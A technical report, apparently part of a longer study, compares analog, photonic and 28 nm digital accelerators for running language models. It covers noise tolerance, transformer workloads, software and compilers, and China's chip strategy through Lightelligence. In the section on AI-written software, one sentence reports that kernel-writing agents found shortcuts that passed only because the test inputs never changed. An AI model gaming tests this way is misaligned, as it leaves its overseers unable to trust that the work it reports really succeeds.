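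Basumallik and colleagues at Lightmatter simulated ABFP on six networks for images, speech, text and recommendations. With blocks of eight numbers, all six lost less than 1 percent of their 32-bit quality. But blocks that short need 16 times as many conversions per MAC as blocks of 128. With the longer blocks and suitable amplification, four networks stayed within 1 percent, and the other two needed further training. ABFP has since worked in the Lightmatter processor described earlier.

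### Training a network to tolerate noise

Hardware-aware training adds random errors to a network's weights during training so that the network still works when the hardware disturbs them. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* reports that, in simulation, many networks trained this way, including some transformers, were as accurate as with floating-point arithmetic. Those networks were small by current standards, and retraining a large language model takes much more computation.

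Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, trained language models to tolerate analog noise using less than 1 percent of the tokens used to train the original models. Because they lacked the original training data, they had each model generate text, then trained a noisy version of the model to imitate the clean one. The noise consisted of random errors of 2 to 3 percent of the largest weight in each channel. Results improved up to about 20 billion tokens, which is still far more than a short fine-tuning run uses. The same trained model can run on many chips, because the random errors are not based on any particular chip's defects.

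Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by transforming the inputs and weights. They subtract the average value of each input and add its effect back digitally. They also rotate the weights and activations, which spreads large values over many channels. For example, the numbers 8, 0, 0 and 0 become 4, 4, 4 and 4. The peak halves, so a converter with the same number of levels can use steps half as large. A digital circuit then reverses the rotation. This adds less than 1 percent to the number of operations.

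In a small Qwen3 model, an activation reached 17,616 on the first token of each prompt but no more than 9 on later tokens. An 8-bit converter with a range wide enough for the first token would round nearly everything else to zero, so the researchers compute that token digitally, once, and store the result.

### What happens to language models

In mixture-of-experts models, noise can also change which experts a token goes to. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *ROMER* that noise sent most tokens to a few experts and left many others idle. Their remedy overwrites the least-used experts with second copies of the busiest ones and averages the two copies, which halves the noise variance. It also compresses the router's scores so that noise affects the choice of experts less. The researchers based their noise model on measurements of a real chip at 25°C and 80°C.

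The table gives accuracy in percent. For DeepSeek-MoE it is the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For the other models it is the average of four multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Language model | Simulated hardware | Remedy | Exact arithmetic | No remedy | With remedy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (4 billion weights) | Phase-change, 8-bit converters | Retraining | 82.1 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 2.4 |
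| Llama-3.2-1B | Phase-change, 8-bit converters | Retraining | 50.2 | 38.5 | 45.5 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | Phase-change, 8-bit converters | Rotation | 82.3 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Phase-change, 8-bit converters | Rotation | 49.4 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 6.6 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | Resistive, 6-bit ADCs | Rotation | 74.4 | 27.0 | 72.2 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE (16 billion weights) | Chip noise at 25°C | Expert copying | 47.1 | 41.5 | 45.0 | 2.1 |
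| DeepSeek-MoE | Chip noise at 80°C | Expert copying | 47.1 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 3.9 |

The scores without a remedy in the first two rows include weight noise but no converter error, so retraining recovered more than the table shows. Larger models lose less accuracy. With 4-bit ADCs, resistive memory and rotation, Phi-4 scored 3.5 points lower than with exact arithmetic, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights scored 10.8 points lower.

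Multiple-choice tests may also understate the damage from analog noise, because an early mistake in a long chain of reasoning can spoil every later step. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning problems. Analog noise reduced its accuracy to 37.98 percent. Training small digital add-ons raised this to 70.74 percent, still about 15 points below the digital version.

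Zhou and colleagues also tested slicing, with inconsistent results. On the model OLMoE, it lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 11.45 to 10.86 at 25°C but raised it from 13.13 to 14.62 at 80°C. Another remedy is to run the sensitive parts on a digital chip. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* does this with the attention layers and the other parts that process every token, which together hold only 5 to 6 percent of the weights, and with the most noise-sensitive experts. This requires a capable digital accelerator as well as the analog one.

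All of these language-model results come from simulations and are sensitive to the assumed noise. When Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the IBM group's set-up, their simulated noise was too mild, so they had to raise the programming error by 10 percent to match the published baseline. That change alone lowered their score by 0.9 points on Phi-3-mini and 1.7 on Llama-3.2-1B. Tests on analog chips have confirmed the benefits of hardware-aware training, but mostly on image and speech networks with fewer than 50 million weights. IBM researchers have also run ALBERT, an older, small language model, on a 14 nm analog chip.

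The simulations also mostly assume phase-change or resistive memory, which a 28 nm logic factory may not have. For SRAM, Karfakis and Gupta simulated arrays with 144 rows, 4-bit weights and 4-bit or 6-bit ADCs. Image networks failed almost completely with one shared setting per layer, but rotation raised their accuracy to 71 to 79 percent. The simulation covered only rounding in the weights and converters, and left out language models.

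### Digital chips can use 4 bits too

An analog chip whose weights have 4 bits of precision should be compared with a digital chip that also uses 4-bit weights. Liquid AI reports that four of its small language models, with 0.23 to 2.6 billion weights, kept about 97 percent of their 16-bit scores after training for 4-bit weights. In the table above, Phi-3-mini also keeps 97 percent with retraining, but Llama-3.2-1B keeps only 91 percent. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that analog hardware is more accurate than 4-bit digital arithmetic. Büchel and colleagues describe their models' accuracy as comparable to that of models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs.

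By the earlier 28 nm estimates, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the energy of a digital MAC with an 8-bit input by 40 percent. It also halves the energy of fetching a weight from DRAM and lets twice as many weights fit in the same memory. A comparison between a noisy analog array and 8-bit digital arithmetic leaves out these savings.

A digital chip can also run a few sensitive layers at 8 or 16 bits and the rest at 4. An analog designer can add converter bits or slices, but the programming error depends on the memory cells and remains after the chip leaves the factory. The IBM group found that the noise-tolerant models it made with hardware-aware training also work well on low-precision digital hardware.

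### Training needs finer steps

Training a network makes many small changes to its weights. If an update is a thousandth of the weight range, a memory needs about 10 bits to record it, and a cell with 16 levels would not change. To calculate each update, training also sends errors backwards through the network, multiplying them by the weights, so noise in those multiplications distorts the updates.

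Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, simulated training on cells with 100 levels. They kept the original weights of Llama models fixed and trained only small added matrices, called low-rank adapters. A digital accumulator collected the updates for each trainable weight until they added up to a full step. For example, if a step is 0.02 and each update is 0.003, the chip changes the cell after the seventh update and carries over the remaining 0.001.

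With noisy inputs, the accumulator raised Llama-3-8B's question-answering score from 28.7 to 43.6, on a scale where 100 means that every answer matches. With noise-free inputs and no accumulator, two training algorithms both scored 35.5, which suggests that hardly any update was large enough to change a cell. The simulation is optimistic in one respect, because it sends the eight most extreme inputs of some layers through error-free converters.

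Accumulators are practical for adapters because adapters have few weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the adapters used by Li and colleagues have 65,536 weights, 0.4 percent as many as the matrix itself. Training the whole model this way would require a precise digital number for every weight, along with the memory and data traffic that analog storage is meant to avoid.

Photonic training has worked on small-scale hardware. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a device with a laser, two modulators and a light receiver that learned to classify and group images of 112 by 112 pixels. It can update weights 60 billion times per second, far faster than any memory cell that needs programming. But it runs at 0.12 TOPS, less than a seven-hundredth of the first TPU's speed, and sorting small images is a much easier test of precision than training a language model.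 A 28 nm digital chip has no comparable difficulty with precision, since the in-memory design described earlier used only a quarter more energy for 16-bit floating-point numbers than for 8-bit integers.

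## Which models can each chip run, and how mature is its software?

A digital accelerator can run any neural network that fits in its memory, though perhaps slowly. Analog and photonic arrays only multiply matrices, and most work well only if one of the two matrices stays fixed. Digital circuits have to do the rest of the work in a transformer, and an actor limited to 28 nm would have to make those circuits at that node. Software for analog and photonic chips is also much less mature than software for digital accelerators, but AI agents have begun to write good code for unfamiliar digital chips within days. They can do the same for the digital parts of an analog or photonic chip, but they can't remove the hardware's noise and drift or speed up its weight changes.

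### One transformer layer, step by step

A transformer layer receives one vector per token. In the example used here, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies it by three fixed weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Attention then compares each query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, as *ABNAT* (2026) sets out. Each comparison gives a score, which the layer scales down, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If a query has scaled scores of 2 and 1 with two tokens, the first token's share is

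e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73

and the second's is 0.27. The output is 73 percent of the first token's value plus 27 percent of the second's. Another fixed matrix mixes this output, and a feed-forward stage applies two larger ones. Normalization steps keep the numbers in a suitable range.

In the original transformer design, the fixed matrices of such a layer hold 12 × 4,096² weights, or about 201 million, and each token uses every weight once. Attention adds 2 × 4,096 MACs for each token in the context (the text so far), so its share of the MACs is

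context length ÷ (24,576 + context length)

Multiplications that do not use fixed weights make up 4 percent of the total for a text of 1,000 tokens, half for about 25,000 and 80 percent for 100,000. An array restricted to fixed weights can therefore do nearly all the multiplication for a short text but only a fifth for a very long one.

| Operation | Digital array | Analog in-memory array | Photonic array |
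|---|---|---|---|
| Projections and feed-forward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention products | Yes | Only with memory that is quick to rewrite | Only with fast modulators or electrical weights |
| Adding partial sums | Digital adders | Digital adders | Digital adders |
| Softmax and normalization | Digital units | Digital units in most designs | Digital units |
| Choosing experts | Digital logic | Digital logic | Digital logic |

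*MXFormer* (2026), a design that uses charge-trap transistors as analog memory, divides the work between analog and digital circuits. Each layer has twelve analog arrays, four for the projections and eight for the feed-forward stage. Two digital systolic arrays of 32 by 64 units compute the attention products, and separate digital circuits compute softmax.

Even fixed layers need some digital processing if they are larger than the array. On a photonic core with 128 inputs, a layer with 4,096 inputs produces 32 partial sums per output, which digital adders must combine. The Heidelberg processor has only nine inputs, so the last layer of its network for photographs, with 8,192 inputs, produces at least 911 partial sums per output. Small systematic errors build up over so many sums. Meyer and colleagues found that running this one layer digitally raised accuracy by 6 percent.

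### Attention, where both operands change

A digital systolic array handles attention like any other multiplication, because it reads both operands from memory. Digital in-memory computing first has to write one operand into its memory array. *CIMple* (2026), a digital SRAM design, stores the queries and values in the array and streams the keys through as inputs, which reduces reads of intermediate results.

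Another approach avoids these writes by merging the query and key matrices into one fixed matrix before the chip runs the model. *A Digital SRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory Macro for Weight-Stationary Dynamic Matrix Multiplication* does this in a digital array, and *ChatGPT at the Speed of Light* (2023) proposes it for a photonic accelerator. The merged matrix can be much larger than the originals. Attention splits its work among several heads. In the example layer, if a head uses queries and keys of 128 numbers, its two matrices hold about 1 million weights, but the merged matrix holds 16.8 million. Many language models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, which a single fixed matrix cannot do.

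An analog array that holds the keys saves less energy than a larger array would, because each score sums only 128 products, however long the text is. By the component estimates used earlier, an analog SRAM array with 128 rows needs about 150 femtojoules per 8-bit MAC, compared with 267 for a digital array. That saves less than half the energy, while a 1,024-row array cuts it sevenfold. Longer texts also produce more scores, and Manea (2026) warns in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that digitizing all of them can cancel the energy and area advantages of analog hardware.

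The keys and values also take up a lot of space. A model with 32 of the example layers stores 262,144 of them per token, which would cover 1.9 mm² at the density of the 28 nm SRAM macro described earlier. Models whose heads share keys and values often need only a quarter to an eighth of that, but a conversation of several thousand tokens would still fill a large chip. Most of the keys and values therefore have to stay in DRAM, and the array must reload them for each new token, which removes much of the benefit of computing inside the memory.

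Manea describes a design that stores values as electric charge in gain cells, which the chip can rewrite quickly, though the charge leaks away. The arrays hold the keys and values and compute both attention products in analog, without converting to digital in between. The design replaces softmax with a simpler function to make this possible. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design that keeps softmax and computes it with analog currents, but this design is theoretical rather than a measured chip.

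Photonic cores with stored weights are less suited to attention, where the matrix changes with every input. A Mach-Zehnder mesh needs a computer to break the matrix down into a setting for each splitter. Zhu and colleagues report that this takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12-by-12 matrix on an ordinary processor, long enough for a mesh running at ten billion vectors per second to process 15 million. An engineer can do this calculation once, in advance, if the weights are fixed, but attention requires repeating it for every input. Microring banks avoid the calculation, but they represent values as the brightness of light, which cannot be negative. One signed multiplication can therefore expand into four, which requires two to four times the hardware and energy.

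Photonic designs for changing operands do not store weights optically. *Lightening-Transformer* uses modulators to encode both matrices and multiplies them through interference between light waves, which preserves their signs. The homodyne processor described earlier also encodes both operands. Lightmatter's processor applies each weight electrically through a resistive DAC, so it can change weights without waiting for an optical part to settle.

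### Softmax, normalization and routing

Softmax and normalization involve far fewer operations than the matrix multiplications, but analog arrays are poorly suited to them. *Trilinear Compute-in-Memory Architecture for Energy-Efficient Transformer Acceleration* (2026) assigns both to a separate digital unit. For softmax, this unit finds the highest score, looks up exponentials in a table, adds them and divides each by the total. Normalization takes two passes over each vector.

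These steps already take noticeable time on digital chips. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) profiled a small Qwen3 model on a Huawei Ascend accelerator. One routine for adding and normalizing vectors ran 56 times per pass and took 8.77 percent of the computing time. If an optical array did everything else instantly, this routine would still limit the speedup to about 11 times.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei benchmark, covers 53 neural-network operations, 24 of which involve no matrix multiplication. The researchers calculated which part of an Ascend chip limits the speed in each of 1,060 test cases. Data movement was the limit in 63 percent, the vector units in 26 percent and the matrix units in 11 percent. A faster matrix multiplier would therefore do little for most of the cases. These percentages are not shares of running time, because real models run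 some operations far more often than others.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small matrix multiplication scores the experts for each token, and digital logic sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. An analog chip that stores 128 experts and uses eight per token leaves 94 percent of its expert arrays idle each time. If the arrays use flash memory, the idle ones draw little power but still take up silicon. A photonic chip too small to hold all the experts has to load the chosen ones, and each often processes only a few tokens per load.

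### What it costs to rewrite the weights

A chip can write SRAM one row per clock tick, so a 1,024-row array takes about 2 microseconds at 500 MHz. Fetching the data from DRAM usually takes more time and energy. A resistive cell can switch in well under a microsecond, but setting it to an analog level usually takes several pulses with a check after each one. Flash is slower still, and erasing a block before writing typically takes milliseconds.

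Zhu and colleagues give programming times of 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds for optical weights, and heaters tend to be at the slow end. The table compares the time needed to load 7 billion weights once. It assumes illustrative values of 10 microseconds to program a resistive cell and 100 microseconds to program a flash cell, with 1,000 cells programmed at a time. The SRAM row uses the two simulated 28 nm chips with bonded DRAM described earlier, and the optical row assumes one 128-by-128 core that sets all its weights at once.

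| Weight storage | Time for 7 billion weights | How often the chip must load them |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM fed from bonded DRAM | 8.5 milliseconds | Every pass through the model |
| Optical core with heaters | 4.3 seconds | Every pass through the model |
| Resistive memory | 70 seconds | Once per model, if it fits |
| Flash | 12 minutes | Once per model, if it fits |

At one pass per token for a single user, the heated optical core would take over four seconds per token, about 500 times as long as the digital chips. A 2-milliwatt heater also uses 20 nanojoules in the 10 microseconds it takes to settle, nearly 700 times the energy of fetching an 8-bit weight from ordinary DRAM. Batching many users would spread this time and energy over more tokens, but at ten billion vectors per second, the core would need a batch of 100,000 vectors to spend as long computing as it does changing its weights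 once.

Faster optical weights need more electronics. Zhu and colleagues describe a design that puts a small capacitor beside each microring to hold its voltage. Shared DACs can then update the array row by row, so an N-by-N array needs N DACs instead of N².

Twelve minutes of programming is a minor obstacle to a monthly model update. Preparation is harder, because an engineer may have to adapt the new model to analog noise and then program and check every chip separately, whereas digital chips can all receive the same file. Small digital adapters could handle minor updates without changing the analog weights, but Li and colleagues did not measure the energy, delay or programming overhead of this approach in their simulations.

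Training requires far more rewriting. At 70 seconds per update, programming alone would take 81 days for 100,000 updates of a model in resistive memory. Flash would take more than two years, and many flash cells wear out after 10,000 to 100,000 erasures. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) proposes a way to train with few conductance levels per cell, but tests it in simulation on small image datasets. Phase-change materials in photonic chips also have limited endurance. SRAM has none of these problems, which is another reason digital hardware is better suited to training.

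### Compilers, debugging and calibration

An accelerator needs kernels, which are small programs that each perform an operation such as softmax, and a compiler, which turns a whole model into instructions for the chip. Nvidia has developed both for its CUDA platform since 2007. Google's XLA compiles models for its TPUs, and Huawei's CANN does so for its Ascend chips.

A new 28 nm digital chip would not inherit any of this automatically, because its instructions and memories would differ. Writing kernels for a new chip can take a lot of work. Programmers writing a kernel for Huawei's CANN, for example, have to decide how to divide each matrix into tiles, where to store the tiles and how to overlap the work of the matrix and vector units. Gao and colleagues say that new attention variants, routing patterns and number formats now appear faster than people can write kernels for them by hand.

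Support can also be slow on mature platforms. *EdgeALM* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, took nearly a year to support the audio model Kimi-Audio after users asked for it. Even then, vLLM could run the model only to understand speech, not to generate it. The model's official roadmap rules out hardware that doesn't use CUDA.

IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit is among the best-developed software for analog chips, but researchers use it mainly as a simulator. It works inside PyTorch, the standard framework for building neural networks. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) notes that its noise and drift models are based on measurements of a million phase-change devices. By default, it runs on ordinary processors or GPUs, according to *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors*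 (2025). *XBTorch* (2026) criticises its reliance on CUDA for acceleration and its lack of built-in tools for faulty cells. A newer version, AIHWKit-Lightning, trains large language models about ten times faster. The kit can show whether a network will tolerate a given kind of analog hardware, but a chip still needs its own compiler, drivers and programming routines.

Photonic prototypes have similar links to PyTorch. Meyer and colleagues trained their networks on digital hardware, used AIHWKit-Lightning to make them tolerate noise, and then ran them on the photonic processor. The same network could run on another copy of the chip without retraining, but engineers must still calibrate each copy by measuring how every modulator responds to voltage and correcting for interference between channels. After calibration, the error stayed within about one percentage point over two hours.

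Compilers for whole models on photonic hardware are still at the research stage. *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) describes a compiler that lists several photonic and electronic ways to perform each operation and chooses among them. In simulations of prompt processing with GPT-2 and Llama-7B, photonic hardware cut energy use by up to 50 percent. The best assignment depended on whether the researchers minimised energy or delay, so sending every multiplication to the optical core isn't always best. Zhu and colleagues say that many photonic studies lack a compiler that accounts for memory, conversion and the time needed to change weights.

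Debugging is also easier on digital hardware, because results repeat exactly if the operations run in the same order. In *CANN Bench*, a 16-bit floating-point kernel normally passes only if its average relative error is below about 0.1 percent, or 0.8 percent in the BF16 format. The Heidelberg processor's error of about 11 percent in its more accurate mode would far exceed both limits, although the two studies define error slightly differently. An engineer working on such a chip has to repeat tests to tell a programming mistake from noise, and small mistakes may stay hidden.

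### Can AI write the missing software?

AI-written code could weaken the argument that new hardware needs years of software development, though early results on unfamiliar chips were poor. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2, given four attempts at each task, wrote correct kernels for 92 percent of tasks in CUDA but only 14 percent in Huawei's Ascend C. But Gao and colleagues cite a method that raised correctness on Ascend tasks from 11 to 83 percent by letting models build on stored experience.

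In Chun's own experiment in September 2026, agents based on two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, spent 12 days writing three kernels for an accelerator from the Korean company FuriosaAI. The accelerator's programming language was new and had little documentation. The agents first summarised the manual, ran small test programs to measure the chip and collected 141 rules about what the compiler would accept. Their kernels were on average 9.3 times as fast as the official baseline, but that baseline was slow. The hardware's limit is a better comparison, and each kernel took only 11 to 25 percent longer than the estimated time needed just to move its weights.

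Yang and colleagues had an agent write all the software needed to run models on their custom FPGA-based digital accelerator. For one audio model, the agent took 36 minutes to write the first working version, which produced 1.79 tokens per second. After 19.5 hours and 127 versions, it reached 12.52 tokens per second. The accelerator has run more than 20 models. Improving the hardware design, also with agents, took 158 days. The researchers had designed the accelerator's instructions to cover large blocks of work, which they think made them easier for an agent to use. A designer of a new 28 nm chip could design instructions this way too.

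Other results are less encouraging, though some used older models. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 110 tasks in one programming language on six hardware platforms. One agent solved 87 percent on Nvidia hardware but 25 percent on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. *KernelShift* (2026) found that strong agents could match or beat production kernels on established Arm instruction sets but struggled when a newer generation changed the programming model. In *AscendGYM*, agents tried to speed up existing Ascend kernels, and about 70 percent of the combinations of model and agent software achieved less than a 1.2-fold speedup. Because those kernels already worked, this is weak evidence about how well agents could write kernels from scratch.

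The studies suggest that AI can greatly shorten software development for a new digital chip, especially if its designers provide good documentation and plenty of test time. CUDA's head start would then be less of a disadvantage for a 28 nm digital accelerator than it was a few years ago. Analog and photonic chips would benefit too, because AI agents could write their compilers, digital kernels and calibration routines.

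But these agents improve code by running it, checking the answer and trying again, which is harder on an analog chip because the answers vary from run to run and from chip to chip. Chun's agents faced noise only in the timing of their kernels, yet in the later stages they had to compare each candidate with the current best 5 to 11 times. They also found shortcuts that worked only because the test inputs never changed. A wide error tolerance would make such shortcuts harder to catch.

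Better software also cannot remove the hardware's physical limits. It can schedule recalibration when resistive cells drift, but the chip still has to stop and measure or reprogram them. It can average repeated measurements to reduce random noise, but this takes more time and energy. It can also arrange the work so that a photonic core changes its weights less often, but a heater that needs 10 microseconds to settle will still take that long after each change.

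## What do builders without leading-edge chips choose?

Builders without leading-edge chips put most of their money into digital accelerators, and the best-selling photonic products connect those accelerators instead of doing their arithmetic. China is the main example. Its chip designers still make digital processors on the best process they can get, and its leading photonic computing company earns about three-quarters of its revenue from optical links.

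These builders' choices are imperfect evidence about what an actor limited to 28 nm should build. China can make chips at 14 nm and in the 7 nm class, so its designers are not limited to 28 nm, and better transistors favour digital designs. Government grants and national prestige also sustain projects that customers alone would not pay for. Companies follow near-term demand, so a product that sells today may not be the one they expect to win in ten years. But these builders have data on costs, yields and orders that published studies rarely include.

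### What each option adds to a 28 nm line

A digital accelerator needs only the transistors, wiring and SRAM that a 28 nm line already makes. The other options add the following.

| Option | Added manufacturing steps | Added parts |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, including in-memory | None | None |
| Analog in SRAM | None, if the capacitors use ordinary metal layers | None |
| Analog in flash | Charge-storing layers and high-voltage transistors | None |
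| Analog in resistive memory | A switching layer between two metal layers | None |
| Photonic | Waveguides, modulators and light detectors, often on separate wafers | Lasers, optical fibres and a bonded electronic chip |

Flash is harder to add than resistive memory because its programming voltages would damage ordinary 28 nm transistors. Resistive cells sit above the transistors and disturb the rest of the manufacturing process less. With either memory, the factory also has to test whether cells hold their analog levels.

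Photonics adds the most manufacturing work, partly because silicon guides light well but emits it very poorly, so the lasers need another material. In Lightelligence's PACE processors, external lasers feed the photonic chip through a precisely aligned array of fibres, according to *業務*, the business chapter of the company's April 2026 listing prospectus. The electronic chip sits face down on the photonic one, connected by thousands of tiny solder bumps. A fault in any of these parts can ruin the whole package. *概要*, the prospectus summary, lists process integration and yield among the main obstacles to mass-producing the next model, PACE 3.

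### Can China supply the photonic parts?

China can probably supply most of the components for photonic accelerators. Lightelligence says that its photonic chips don't need an advanced node and that their supporting electronics come from mature production lines. MERICS points to China's existing strengths in lasers and fibre optics. Another company's listing document, also titled *業務* (2026), describes mass production of optical modules for AI data centres, using silicon photonics made with mature chip processes.

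Export controls delayed Lightelligence's chips even though they used a mature process. An unnamed foundry based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, made wafers for its PACE 2 processor and delivered the first in June 2024. Others were still at the foundry that November, when the United States told some chipmakers to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. Lightelligence received the remaining wafers only in December 2025, after the US Bureau of Industry and Security classified the product. It has since moved production to foundries in mainland China, which it says match the earlier supplier's performance. The company also depends on American chip-design software, as many digital designers do.

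China is building capacity in newer photonic materials too. In June 2025 CHIPX, a photonics centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, announced that it had completed a production line for thin-film lithium niobate, the material used in the fast modulators of the homodyne processor described earlier. The line can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar European lines, although MERICS still classes it as a research line. It makes only the optical part of an accelerator, and its yearly capacity equals 3,000 twelve-inch wafers by area, which a large logic factory can process within a week.

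Prinano's stamping method is harder to judge because, as Uko notes, the company has not disclosed production volumes, yields, defect densities or customer shipments. Defects and worn stamps have long kept stamping out of high-volume chipmaking. The method suits photonic chips better than processors, because photonic chips contain many repeated patterns and tolerate more misalignment.

### The photonic computing bet

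The photonic computing laboratory that opened in Shanghai in June 2026 is a joint project of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence. The Next Web reports that city officials coordinated funding for it from several science programmes. Jiang says the laboratory will work on chip architectures, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Its director has warned of unsolved scientific problems and missing software, which suggests that the state is still funding research on photonic computing rather than buying a finished alternative to digital chips.

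Investors have been less cautious. *Lightelligence jumps 383% on Hong Kong debut* (Li, 2026) reports that Lightelligence's shares rose 383 percent on 28 April 2026, their first day of trading in Hong Kong. That valued the company at HK$81.5 billion, about 700 times its 2025 revenue. The listing raised HK$2.38 billion after costs, about 70 percent of which will go to research and development over five years.

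The share price is weak evidence about optical arithmetic, because most of the company's revenue comes from elsewhere. The first three columns below come from *財務資料*, the prospectus's financial chapter. The 2026 figures come from 证券时报's *曦智科技上市后首份财报* (2026), a newspaper report on the company's first results after listing.

| Revenue in millions of yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
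| Optical computing | 38.2 | 13.2 | 22.1 | 19.1 |
| Optical interconnects | 0 | 47.0 | 84.3 | 60.7 |
| Computing's share | 100% | 22% | 21% | 24% |

Even the computing revenue overstates the demand for optical processors. In 2023, 88 percent of that revenue came from development services, such as technical support and prototypes for research institutions. In 2025, more than half came from one customer in blockchain research, which bought a server system containing several PACE 2 cards. Most other buyers use the cards for research, testing or pilot projects.

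Interconnects make up an even larger share of future orders. The prospectus lists framework agreements and letters of intent, some of them non-binding, worth 445 million yuan for 2026 and 2027. Of this, 425 million yuan is for interconnects and 20 million is for a computing system. Lightelligence expects nearly all its revenue to come from interconnects until 2027.

About 60 percent of Lightelligence's research and development staff work on optical computing, so the company is still making a serious long-term bet on it. But government grants fund part of that work. In 2025 they made up most of the company's 191.7 million yuan of other income, which exceeded its total revenue of 106.4 million. That revenue could not have covered its research budget of 479 million.

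Some of the company's technical claims are modest. It puts the original PACE's efficiency at 2.38 TOPS/W including lasers, about the same as the first TPU's, although PACE takes only one-bit inputs. It also says its computing cards should work alongside GPUs, which would still handle control, nonlinear functions and general-purpose work. The prospectus cites a forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that optical chips will grow from under 0.5 percent of China's AI inference chip market in 2025 to 20 percent in 2040. A company selling shares has reason to choose an optimistic forecast, but even this one leaves digital chips with most of the market.

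PACE 3 will be a better test. It has a 256-by-256 optical matrix and supports several number formats, including 16-bit and 8-bit floating point. By August 2026 Lightelligence had sent both the photonic and electronic designs for manufacture and received the first photonic chips. It plans to give customers engineering samples in the first half of 2027.

Lightelligence is designing PACE 3 mainly for generating text with large language models. More energy-efficient arithmetic saves almost no energy in this task when the chip serves a single user. The company is therefore also prioritizing memory bandwidth and putting memory in the same package as the photonic chip. If PACE 3 generates text quickly, much of that speed may come from its memory, which a digital chip could also use.

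### Why Lightmatter put interconnects first

Lightmatter made a similar turn earlier. Three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company in 2017 to compute with light. It presented its photonic accelerator, Envise, in 2020 and a photonic interconnect, Passage, a year later. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* describes the plan as solving the interconnect bottleneck first and transforming computation afterwards. The company plans new interconnect products for 2026, 2027 and 2028, but a complete photonic computing system only for 2030 or later.

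Lightmatter's reasons are that GPUs in large systems spend most of their time waiting for data and that customers need to connect millions of chips now. The company also argues that moving data would limit a computer's efficiency even if arithmetic used almost no energy. This agrees with the earlier memory calculations, and it is notable because Lightmatter has built one of the few working photonic processors.

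Lightmatter has chosen to sell the interconnect first, though it still promotes photonic computing as a long-term goal. It now lists Envise at 262 trillion operations per second (TOPS) per watt, about 320 times the efficiency implied by the published speed and power of Lightmatter's working processor. The figure is also four times that processor's speed of 65.5 TOPS, so it may be a speed mislabeled as an efficiency.

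Lightmatter can buy advanced electronics from American and Taiwanese suppliers, so export controls did not force this choice. In 2024 it was valued at $4.4 billion and formed partnerships to manufacture in volume. A builder without leading-edge chips might have stronger reasons to pursue photonic arithmetic, but it would face the same difficulty moving data.

### Digital chips on older processes

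China's digital effort is much larger. The Next Web reports a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run largely on domestic chips by 2028. The total is about a thousand times what Lightelligence raised, though much of it would pay for buildings, power and other equipment.

Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator is made on a 7 nm-class process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC has since developed a more advanced process, N+3, without EUV machines, and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that SMIC used it to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' analysts doubt that N+3 will be commercially viable for data-centre chips, which are much larger, because the process is new and yields would be low, but they suggest that China may keep developing it out of national pride.

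A simple yield model shows why size matters. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

At an illustrative defect density of 0.5 per square centimetre, 61 percent of 1 cm² phone chips would work, but only 2 percent of 8 cm² accelerators would. If a mature 28 nm process had a tenth as many defects, 67 percent of the accelerators would work. Real yields differ because designers can disable faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest. Even so, speed and efficiency figures leave out a 28 nm factory's advantage in making large digital chips.

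Huawei is also changing its designs to work around its lithography limits. Uko reports that Huawei's LogicFolding architecture, announced in 2026, allows the company to develop high-performance processors without restricted EUV machines. Like the stacked DF1000 chip described earlier, which combines 14 nm logic with DRAM, LogicFolding is meant to get more from digital electronics on available processes. The DF1000 is the closer parallel for a builder limited to 28 nm, because its designers accepted an older logic process and improved the memory.

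### Analog start-ups

Analog companies offer weaker evidence, because the best-known ones are American and can buy newer chips. Mythic, whose flash chip uses a 40 nm process, ran out of money in 2022 but raised $125 million in December 2025. EnCharge AI raised more than $100 million in early 2025 and that May announced its first product, the EN100, for laptops and workstations. EnCharge's published case for analog arithmetic relies on an SRAM macro made on a 28 nm-class process.

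Mythic is free to buy newer logic, so it probably uses 40 nm because embedded flash is available there. Investors evidently think analog chips might find a market, especially in devices with little power to spare. But their funding is weak evidence on whether a country short of advanced chips should choose analog for its data centres, and China's large accelerator programmes have not chosen it.

### Light between digital chips

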